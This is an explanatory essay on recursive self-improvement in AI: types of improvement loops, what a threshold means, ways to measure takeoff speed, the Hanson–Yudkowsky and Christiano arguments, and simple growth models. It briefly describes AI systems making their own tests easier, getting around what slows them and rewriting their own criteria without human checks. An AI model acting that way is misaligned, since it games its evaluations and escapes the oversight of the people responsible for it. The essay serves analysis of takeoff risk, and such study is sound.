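# Recursive self-improvement in AI: threshold or continuum, and what each kind of loop implies for takeoff speed

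## Self-improvement loops, thresholds and takeoff speed

In recursive self-improvement, gains in AI capability raise the rate of further gains. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that designs a better machine, and it stayed theoretical for decades. AI companies now use their models to write code, produce training data and run experiments for the next models, and several expect this process to run with little human help soon. People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement starts at a definite threshold or develops gradually from ordinary engineering. They also disagree about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI capability would rise from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

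A small example has most of the parts of a self-improvement loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid describes an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools and memory until it reaches a stopping condition) assigned to raise the score of another model, Kimi K3, on a set of 89 tasks. The agent repeatedly ran the tasks, looked at the failures, edited one part of the code around the model, tested again and kept the edits that worked. After 17 hours and about $50 of computing, Kimi K3 solved 79 of the tasks, up from 69. The useful edits were ordinary fixes: better retries, a check for when the model was going in circles, and better handling of running processes.

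The editing agent is the generator, the part of the loop that proposes changes. The 89 tasks and their checks are the evaluator, which scores each proposal and so defines what "better" means. Other loops use a proof checker, a second model or a human rater as the evaluator. The agent edited the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a bare model into an agent. The loop is part of a larger research process, which people carried out in this case. They chose the model and the benchmark, thought a higher score was worth paying for, and could then decide whether to use the result in building a successor.

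Kimi K3 ended up with a better harness and solved ten more tasks, but that does not amount to recursion. Schmid points out that the run did not show whether the updated system had become better at finding its next change. One could test this by starting a second run from the improved system and comparing it with an equally long run from the original, on problems that leave both room to improve. If the improved system finds useful edits no faster, the loop has improved the system without increasing its rate of improvement.

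### Bounded, persistent and coupled loops

A loop is bounded when its evaluator and improvement procedure stay fixed while the output or the model gets better. The Kimi K3 run was bounded because its tasks and its procedure of testing, inspecting and editing stayed the same throughout. A fixed test also limits how much improvement the loop can detect, since a system that solves all 89 tasks can't score any higher. This limit can be very high (there are always more theorems for a proof checker to check), so knowing that a loop is bounded doesn't help much in predicting how far it can go in practice.

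Most discussion of bounded loops concerns the evaluator, but the fixed improvement procedure also matters. In 2025 Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar criticized self-improving agents for hard-coding their method of improvement and varying only what it improves. Such an agent can rewrite its tools many times without ever reconsidering how it chooses what to rewrite.

A persistent loop keeps its changes and builds them into the system that makes the next change. An agent that reruns a failing program until it works has kept a better program, but the agent itself is unchanged when it starts the next task. If it stores a new tool and uses that tool afterwards, the loop is persistent. If agent A edits agent B's harness but A never changes, the loop is not persistent in the full sense, even if B's improvements last. The Kimi K3 run would count as fully persistent only if the editing agent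 worked through the harness it had edited.

In coupled loops, gains in the generator, the evaluator and the research process raise one another's rate of improvement. A better generator might write harder tests, which might select better training data. A model trained on that data might design more informative experiments, and those might lead to a better generator. If stronger tests improve the generator but the generator contributes nothing to the tests or to the research, the influence runs only one way and the loops are not coupled.

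Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress, and treats the one in which AI designs better AI software as the classic case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers only that loop. It argues that once AI can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the stock of hardware stopped growing. Coupling between generator, evaluator and research process could therefore matter a great deal before AI has any effect on chip factories.

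A loop can have more than one of these three properties. "Bounded" refers to what stays fixed, "persistent" to what the system keeps, and "coupled" to what feeds into what. If a model revises an essay against a fixed checklist and then forgets the episode, its loop is bounded but not persistent. If the same model trains on its own correct answers to a fixed set of mathematics problems, its loop is bounded and persistent. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own tests is not in a bounded loop, though it may first use that permission to make the tests easier.

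The properties can also depend on the period studied. A company might keep its tests fixed during each training run, then use its latest model to write new ones between runs. Each run is then bounded, although over a year the runs may form part of a coupled set. A loop need not be bounded first, then persistent, then coupled.

### What people count as self-improvement

Outside these definitions, usage varies. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into the making of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because developers already used one generation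 of models to write code for the next. He is right under the broad definition, but under the strict one the process has not yet begun. The two answers differ only in how they define the term.

Schmid sets a different condition. The system must make a lasting change that improves both its performance and its ability to produce later improvements. It must also get better at judging, so that each round faces a harder test that the system still cannot cheat. He finds no public system that does this. The condition is demanding, and its definition arguably assumes a theory of what will sustain improvement. A system that doubled the speed of its own research against an unchanged test would fail Schmid's condition, though it would clearly matter for takeoff speed.

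*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the broader definitions of self-improvement, which covers two different processes during use. In test-time learning, the system changes part of its state, such as its weights, prompts or memory. In test-time scaling, it uses more computation on a problem by sampling many answers, searching or calling tools, and typically keeps nothing after it answers. Only test-time learning can make a loop persistent. The survey distinguishes both from a third case, in which a developer saves signals from deployment and trains on them later. This delayed route may matter more for recursive self-improvement than either of the others, because it can carry experience with one model over to its successor.

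*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the broadest survey of this work, sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Typical methods | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in deployment | Revising outputs, updating weights for one query, editing the harness | 393 |
| Its learned behaviour, through training | Training on data, rewards or problems that the model generates | 340 |
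| Its evaluator | Building stronger judges, verifiers and scoring rubrics | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is loop closure, or how far the loop runs without human review. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal drives improvement, while people audit results and decide what to deploy. At the other end is a closed loop, in which the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

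Nearly all of the papers fall in the middle, and nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, which Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement. They contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Closed loops are rare in every column of the grid. Chen and colleagues consider the most important closed loop to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody checking.

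How long improvements last varies a lot within the table's first row. A revised answer is lost when the episode ends, a weight update made during use may last for a session, and changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely. So one system in the row can be much more likely than another to carry its gains into later work.

The category sizes partly reflect the searches, because the corpus combines 871 papers from a first search with 379 from a second search aimed at topics the first had covered thinly. One annotator made the classifications and corrections, and about 54 papers in the second batch were only loosely relevant. About three quarters of the corpus dates from 2026, which is too recent to tell which results will last. The largest gap is in work at AI companies, which probably run the most advanced loops, because outsiders see only what they choose to publish. The near-universal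 human auditing in the literature is therefore good evidence about public research but rather weak evidence about company practice.

The grid also does not capture coupling between different kinds of improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would record a single system that improved its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method as three separate entries, without linking them. Even if every cell contained successful experiments, the grid would not show whether success in one column speeds up progress in the others.

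### Three meanings of "threshold"

A threshold can be a level of capability. Forethought's argument, for example, starts at the point where AI systems can fully automate AI research and development. Researchers could in principle test for this level, but they would first have to agree on which tasks the job includes and how reliably a system must do them.

The word can also refer to a degree of autonomy, the point at which no human remains in the loop. Elon Musk had this in mind in March 2026 when he said that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improvements to xAI's Grok models. He added, the Los Angeles Times reported, that full automation might arrive by the end of the year and no later than 2027. Autonomy depends on a company's decisions as well as on its technology. A company could keep a reviewer on every change to an extremely capable system, or remove the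 reviewer from a poor one, which would then run unattended without improving. Chen and colleagues cite work in which models that criticised their own output, with no outside check, mostly reworded it.

The third kind of threshold is a tipping point in the feedback. Below it, each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away, while above it each gain leads to a larger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, compared this to an early nuclear reactor, or pile, in a 2021 exchange. An hour before there was a critical pile, there was an almost critical one. In a pile, each fission releases neutrons that may set off others. If 100 fissions lead to 99 in the next generation, the reaction fades, but if they lead to 101, it grows until something stops it. A tiny adjustment can move a pile from the first case to the second. In AI research, the equivalent measure is a reproduction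 number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of the research. Its tipping point is 1.

Capability can rise smoothly through a tipping point of this kind. Suppose each new model is slightly better at research than the last, and the feedback strengthens a little each time. At some model, the feedback passes the critical value. A chart of capability may not show any visible change there, because the gains just before and just after that point are almost the same size. The curve bends later, after the larger gains have added up.

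A system can pass a tipping point and still take off slowly. The delay depends on the development cycle, which is the time it takes for an improvement to make a successor system more productive at research. If each gain is 1% larger than the one before and a cycle takes a year, the gains are only about 10% larger after a decade. If a cycle takes a day, they are almost 38 times larger after a year.

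A sudden jump in capability also need not push the feedback past a threshold. A new training method might make every model much better within a month but leave the next such method just as hard to find. Smooth or sudden gains in benchmark scores therefore don't settle whether the feedback has a threshold. People who see a continuum in capability and people who expect a threshold in the feedback could both be right.

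### Two ways to measure takeoff speed

Older discussions classified takeoffs by how long they took. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A duration means little without a clear start and end, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

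Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A similar version of the test uses an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, output takes more than twenty years to double. Slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest worldwide growth on record. It is slow in that people would have some warning, because the world would change visibly for several years before the first one-year doubling.

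A takeoff can count as slow under this test even if AI output grows very rapidly. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1% to 100% of human output. That very nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did. There would be no earlier four-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast.

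Christiano argued that slow takeoff means a larger effect on the world, sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" holds only relative to the date when superintelligence comes within reach. Slow-takeoff views usually put the large effects at a later calendar date than fast-takeoff views do. He also doubted that the change would show up in world output, since growth might stay ordinary until a sudden end. This second objection has some force, because output depends on laws, factories and customers' habits, and research inside a few companies could speed up long before any of these change. World output is still useful for judging how much warning society would get.

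Measuring what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, avoids part of the delay. The Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. But this interval starts well below human-level research ability, so part of it comes before takeoff as defined above.

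For research, a more convenient measure is the number of years of earlier progress compressed into one year. To calculate it, we measure the annual pace of progress in some quantity over a baseline period, then work out how many years at that pace would match the new year's progress. If better algorithms used to cut the computing needed for a given result threefold every year, a year that brings a 27-fold cut has compressed three years into one, because three threefold cuts multiply to 27. Dividing 27 by 3 to get nine years would be wrong, because the yearly gains multiply rather than add.

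If AI research makes three years of progress at the old rate in a single year, that shows it has sped up but not why. If every later year also brings three years of the old progress, research has moved to a faster but steady pace. A rise from three years to five and then nine would fit recursive self-improvement better, though it would not prove it. A company that keeps adding researchers and chips can also fit more of the old progress into each successive year, even if its AI contributes little.

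## Arguments for a threshold and for a continuum

### Machines that build better machines

The idea of a threshold goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on machines that build machines was published in 1966, after his death. A factory is normally more complicated than the things it makes. If that held for every machine, a line of machines building machines would get simpler with each generation and soon stop. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and some of their descendants have become more complex. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his claim that above this size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

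Evidence from biology supports a critical size of this kind, but we can infer little from it about how fast improvement will be. Most descendants of bacteria are still bacteria, even though bacteria have been above the critical size for more than three billion years.

I. J. Good's 1965 argument concerns intelligence rather than complexity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could presumably design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned this conclusion.

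The step from people to a first better machine is fairly safe, although Good compared his machine with individuals, and AI is developed by a field of many thousands. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap. The step from one better machine to an explosion is much weaker, because each machine could improve on the last by less. Suppose the first scores 100 and its successors score 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the previous one. The machines would keep improving forever without reaching 120. In Yampolskiy's software example, a compiler, which translates other programs and speeds them up, might become 20% faster when applied to its own code, 3% faster on the second pass and soon no faster at all.

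In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added a premise that rules out shrinking gains. His proportionality thesis, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again. After 25 generations, the machines are almost eleven times as intelligent as people, assuming that intelligence has a scale on which ratios are meaningful.

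If the thesis is true, superintelligence follows, but a fast takeoff need not. If each generation takes a year, the 25 generations take 25 years and progress is steadily exponential. If the first takes a year and each later one also works 10% faster than the one before, all 25 take about ten years, and the last takes about five weeks. The thesis is also the point in dispute. Anyone who expects research to get harder as it advances will deny it, and the argument includes no measurement that might change their mind.

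In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom instead placed the threshold at what he called the crossover, the point where a system starts to contribute most of the effort that goes into improving it. He treated the rate of improvement as optimisation power, roughly the skilled effort applied to improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. People supply nearly all of the effort at first, but the system supplies more as it becomes more capable. After the crossover, each improvement adds to the main source of further improvement, so growth could become very rapid.

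Total effort doesn't jump at the crossover. If people supply 100 units of effort and the system's contribution rises from 99 to 101, the total goes from 199 to 201. Well before the crossover, growth depends mostly on how many people a company hires, but well after it, growth depends on whether the system's effort rises faster than recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises faster, progress slows even though the system is doing nearly all the work.

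*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* says that in 2013 and 2014 people in the field were mostly disputing claims that human-level AI was impossible or that AI could never exceed people by much. Good and Chalmers offer a reasonable answer to those claims, but their reasoning does much less to show whether takeoff would last two years or twenty.

### The nuclear pile

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the analogy of a nuclear pile to argue that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold of criticality. His 2013 paper gives the history in more detail. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, each neutron led to 1.0006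 others on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when the level had risen roughly 16,000-fold.

Crossing a threshold does not by itself determine how fast growth will be. In Fermi's first nuclear pile, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, just above the threshold of 1, and the reaction rate doubled about every two minutes. The pile exceeded 1 only because of the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when short-lived fission products decay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, the late neutrons would correspond to slow steps such as long training runs or building chip factories. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff partly because an AI could rewrite its own software, or acquire more existing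 hardware, without waiting for new factories.

A nuclear pile below the critical point still multiplies neutrons that come from outside. If each neutron leads to 0.9 others on average, one outside neutron eventually leads to ten in total, counting itself. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. By analogy, AI that could not yet sustain its own progress might already multiply the effect of human research many times. People would then see a steep rise before the threshold, unless the feedback went from weak to strong in a single step. The multiplication takes many generations to build up, so slow development cycles would hide part of it.

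Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy, and AI research differs from a nuclear pile in ways that could make runaway feedback either less or more likely. AI research uses up its easy ideas and may weaken its own feedback, whereas a pile's uranium barely changes in half an hour. But unlike uranium, which can't push a control rod back out, a capable AI might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

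The 2013 paper cites human evolution as evidence that the feedback would be strong. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence seem not to have required exponentially more evolutionary effort. People then built science and industry with brains they could not redesign. Since an AI could redesign itself, Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than ours. The evolutionary premise is shaky. He called his own statement of it "incredibly oversimplified", and *New report*, his summary of the paper, notes that selection for intelligence was probably increasing over the period, so the effort could have grown even if the stretches of time were similar.

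The paper also describes the opposite outcome, an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose gains rise only with the logarithm of the work done. An AI that puts a million units of work into improving itself gains about 14 units. If it adds those 14 units to its next effort, the next gain is about 0.00001 units larger.

In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a process that feeds its output back into its own rate of progress should either stall or accelerate explosively, because only an exact law of diminishing returns would keep its growth gradual. The world economy fits this view poorly, since it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades while people reinvested wealth and knowledge in producing more of both. Yudkowsky thought that bureaucracy and conflicting incentives slowed human economic growth, and that an AI would lack them. But AI companies have plenty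 of both, which will slow AI research for as long as it happens inside a company.

### Many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff). Hanson began by observing that firms use tools to improve other tools, often in a circle, so that A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. Occasionally a group of tools improves together very quickly, but the burst usually runs out. Hanson counted at most three bursts in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that claimed to have found tools that would improve one another so fast that the company would soon outgrow everyone else, and asked what it would take for an investor to believe this.

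His answer was that it would take a great deal, because most progress comes from many small innovations, which are spread across many firms and soon reach the rest. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, one project would have to find most of its improvements by itself and keep them from leaking.

In 2008, as Cunningham quotes him, Hanson thought that machine intelligence could shorten the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the acceleration would happen across a whole economy or inside a single project.

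Yudkowsky replied that this depends on how well improvements spread. Ideas cross borders, which helps poorer countries catch up. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%. Genetic improvements in our ancestors' brains could not spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further behind. AI projects that were behind could catch up more easily if projects published their work and used similar designs than if they were secretive and their designs were incompatible. If improvements brought high enough returns, a lead of a few days could become decisive before anyone copied the discovery behind it.

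The reply shows how one project could pull ahead of the others if returns were very high, but the two men's original disagreement was about how high the returns would be. Whether there is a threshold is also a separate question from whether progress is concentrated in one project. Self-sustaining acceleration could begin at a threshold and spread across many companies, or build up gradually inside one.

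Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that one kind of growth can encourage another in a loop, but Hanson pointed out that many such loops never produce accelerating growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing a loop's strength by suddenly improving the tool and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. His example was Intel, whose engineers use computers to design chips. Chips then doubled in power every 18 months, and he guessed that this would take 19 months if the engineers had computers from 1998, or 17 if they had sealed computers from 2018. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

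A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 computers, because the simulations were too large. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, but neither had figures from Intel. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 post on the LessWrong forum, suggests another reason the feedback may be weaker than it looks. Each generation of computers helps to design the next, but designing the next one in the same time takes twice as much computing power, so the improvement goes into keeping up with the harder job.

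### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument for slow takeoff is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any decisive AI system first, because it is easier to build. Since that version would be almost as useful, he expected the economy to change before superintelligence arrived. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is bad at improving AI to come first, then AI that is mediocre at it, and then AI that is great at it.

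The argument for a continuum assumes that someone will build a slightly worse system first, which is hard to dispute, and that this system will have only slightly smaller effects, which is easier to dispute. An almost critical mass of uranium is close to a critical one in engineering terms, but it does not explode. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about minds. Human intelligence may have depended on many factors that all had to be good enough. If so, an AI held back only by something like long-term memory could jump in practical ability once its memory was good enough.

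The share of research projects an AI completes could rise sharply even if its accuracy on each step improves only slightly. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes fewer than one project in a hundred. At 99% it completes 37, and at 99.9% it completes 90.

A good answer from Christiano's side is that nobody has to leave the AI alone. A researcher who catches the failed steps can get useful work out of the 95% system, so much of the benefit arrives early. This answer is weaker where checking a step takes nearly as long as doing it. Christiano himself still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

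### Stages of autonomy

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a gradual change inside one company. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The paper gives no date for the last stage, "closing the loop", in which agents would build and train models themselves.

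Anthropic argues that progress could compound well before that stage. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Its model Claude is already good at this kind of work. So even if people still chose the direction, each could steer far more research than before.

The stages measure how much work people have handed over, not how much faster research has become. The last stage differs from the others because AI would have to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic reports large gaps in these abilities and allows that more data and computing power might not produce great research judgement. Progress could therefore be smooth through the earlier stages and stop before the last. Anthropic also reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for that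 last stage, so its definition sets a threshold even though it describes a gradual process.

A good reason to treat full automation as a threshold for speed is that any work left to people limits how fast research can go. If people do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, however good the AI gets. If people do 1%, the limit is a hundredfold. Automating the last human step removes this limit. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem, when human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing more of the code.

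Christiano argued that by the time a company removes people from a process, AI will be able to do their part almost as well, so people will be making a modest contribution rather than holding everything up. This seems right if AI improves fairly evenly and the company is free to reassign work as it goes. But the argument fails if law or caution keeps people in place long after they have become the slowest part, and removing them could then produce a real jump.

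Thickstun's remark that models have for years helped to build their successors also supports a continuum, at least in what developers do. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he adds that attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to those leaps. He expects research to speed up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. The years of minor gains show that some feedback is not enough for takeoff, but they don't settle this disagreement, because people who believe in a threshold also expect such gains below it, however long they continue.

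### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, proposed distinguishing between two kinds of recursion. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. This is very common, as when smiths used iron to make iron, or railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion means that a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened, and notes that even people don't design their children's brains.

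That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving faster, and Ball accepted this as good evidence of weak recursion. He saw almost no evidence of strong recursion, because he suspected that people were still specifying most of the tasks. He used the distinction to argue against banning the use of AI to improve AI, a ban that would hurt his employer. But he also wrote that weak recursion could bring a faster rise in capability over the next year or so than any yet seen.

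Ball's terms can cause confusion because his distinction is about autonomy, while Yudkowsky used "strong recursion" in 2008 for feedback powerful enough to change the shape of a growth curve. A company in which people approve every decision could have strong recursion in Yudkowsky's sense but only weak recursion in Ball's.

One way to look for Ball's line is to imagine AI research without people. Ajeya Cotra, whose automation milestones Cunningham quotes, names three points. At adequacy, the work could just barely continue without people. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, the work would go better without people. Strong recursion seems to begin at adequacy, since a system that plans and builds a successor qualifies however slowly it works.

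A company could in principle test for adequacy by giving a system a small development project and letting nobody steer it. The result would depend on how long the trial lasted, whether people could repair broken machines, and whether a system working towards its owner's goal counted as planning for itself. If we agreed on these points, the line would be fairly definite, but it would also be partly a convention.

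Even if there is a definite threshold, takeoff need not start there. Research could progress slowly at adequacy, with each successor barely better than the last, and the reproduction number could already be well above 1 at parity, while people still set priorities. The threshold matters more for control, which was Ball's own concern. He wants laws and norms that keep people in practical charge of how AI develops.

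### What the "self" is

Whether a technology builds its own successor depends on what counts as the technology. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and suggests that where we draw a system's boundaries affects our understanding of what it can do. Yampolskiy had run into a similar problem: a system that keeps rewriting itself may end up with hardly any of its original code. He suggested the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the question. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an easy version, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from a hard version, in which an AI creates a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals.

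Whether self-improvement looks like a threshold or a continuum depends largely on where we draw the boundary of the self-improving system. If we draw it around one running model, very little self-improvement has happened, because a model that helps to train its successor has not changed itself. If we draw it around a company, including its staff, chips and models, self-improvement began when the company first used its own products in its research. If we draw it around civilisation, self-improvement has been going on for thousands of years. For takeoff speed, the useful boundary includes everything needed for a gain to speed up later research. At present that includes several generations of models and the people who fund, direct and review the work.

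Salvaggio also doubts that a fully enclosed loop would keep improving. He compares it to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. With nothing outside to redirect it, he argues, the system settles on the same kinds of task and its output breaks down into noise. Acoustic feedback also has a threshold. The howl starts when the sound comes back louder than it went in, and it then grows very quickly, but mostly at one pitch. An AI loop could likewise have powerful feedback that improves only one score. Salvaggio's objection is weaker for a loop that gets new information from experiments or a proof checker, because those can expose errors the system would not have found by itself.

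### What argument cannot settle

If each new AI model makes research 10% more productive, research speeds up when each advance is 9% harder to find than the last, and slows down when each is 11% harder. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines is consistent with both cases, as is Hanson's about many small innovations. Reasoning without data cannot determine which case holds.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked each side to write down how much further improvement it expected from a given investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the answers. *New report* calls the minimal conditions for starting a takeoff "the great open uncertainty". In a July note, METR (2026) chose not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead asked whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

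An AI company could now run a rough version of the test Yudkowsky imagined for Intel. It could give its newest model to one group of researchers and a year-old model to another, with equal computing power, and compare how much each group improved the next system. One trial would measure how much more the newer model helps. To learn whether the feedback sustains itself, the company would have to repeat the trial over several generations of models and compare the extra help with the extra difficulty of each advance.

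## Mathematical models of one improvement loop

An equation can show how progress changes depending on whether AI's extra help outweighs the extra difficulty of research. Forethought introduces its model with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

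Suppose instead that the second doubling needs three papers and the third 4.5. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in this one because the number of researchers doubles each time while each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

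### Returns to research against hardening

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, state the model as an equation. With A for the level of AI software and R for the amount of research labour, a simplified version is:

growth rate of A = c × R^L × A^(−B)

The growth rate is proportional, as in 10% a month, and c is a constant. L is the return to research labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^L, so the pace doubles if L is 1. B is research hardening, and each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^B. Software counts as doubled when AI's total research output rises by as much as it would if the same hardware ran twice as many copies, so the measure includes smarter models as well as more efficient ones.

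Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, research labour rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(L − B)

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(L − B), so the next doubling takes 2^(B − L) times as long as the one before. Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on the ratio r = L/B. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

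The same ratio applies to research by people, so we can estimate it before AI does all the work. Suppose the number of human researchers grows steadily and software improves at a steady pace. The added labour must then exactly offset the increasing difficulty of improving the software. One doubling of labour multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^L, and L/B doublings of software cancel that gain. So r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

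If L is 1 and the first doubling takes a time T, the time needed for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, depends heavily on r. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the ten take about 53T. At r = 1, they take 10T. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and the ten take 6.3T. If T is a month, the totals are about four and a half years, ten months and just over six months.

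When r is below 1, software in this model still improves without limit, and the early doublings can be quick. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 32-fold in ten months. Forethought calls this a fizzle, but reckons it is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from growing hardware. A government trying to keep up might therefore have trouble telling a fizzle from an explosion during the first year.

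The value of r determines whether successive doublings get faster or slower, and L affects how sharply their pace changes. L is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's efforts, and because more thinking does not fully make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply an L of about 0.3. Ten doublings then take about 15T at r = 0.7 and 8.6T at r = 1.2. The slower loop takes less than twice as long as the faster one, compared with more than eight times as long when L is 1. We can therefore infer little about takeoff speed from r being slightly above 1 unless we also know L and the length of the first doubling.

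At r = 1.2 and L = 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 9.2T. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. Davidson and Houlden therefore set a ceiling on software and lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away. Each doubling then lowers r by 0.04, so r falls to 1 after five doublings. Progress speeds up while software improves 32-fold, then slows down over the remaining 25 doublings. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this rule for the decline is very specific and might be too fast or too slow.

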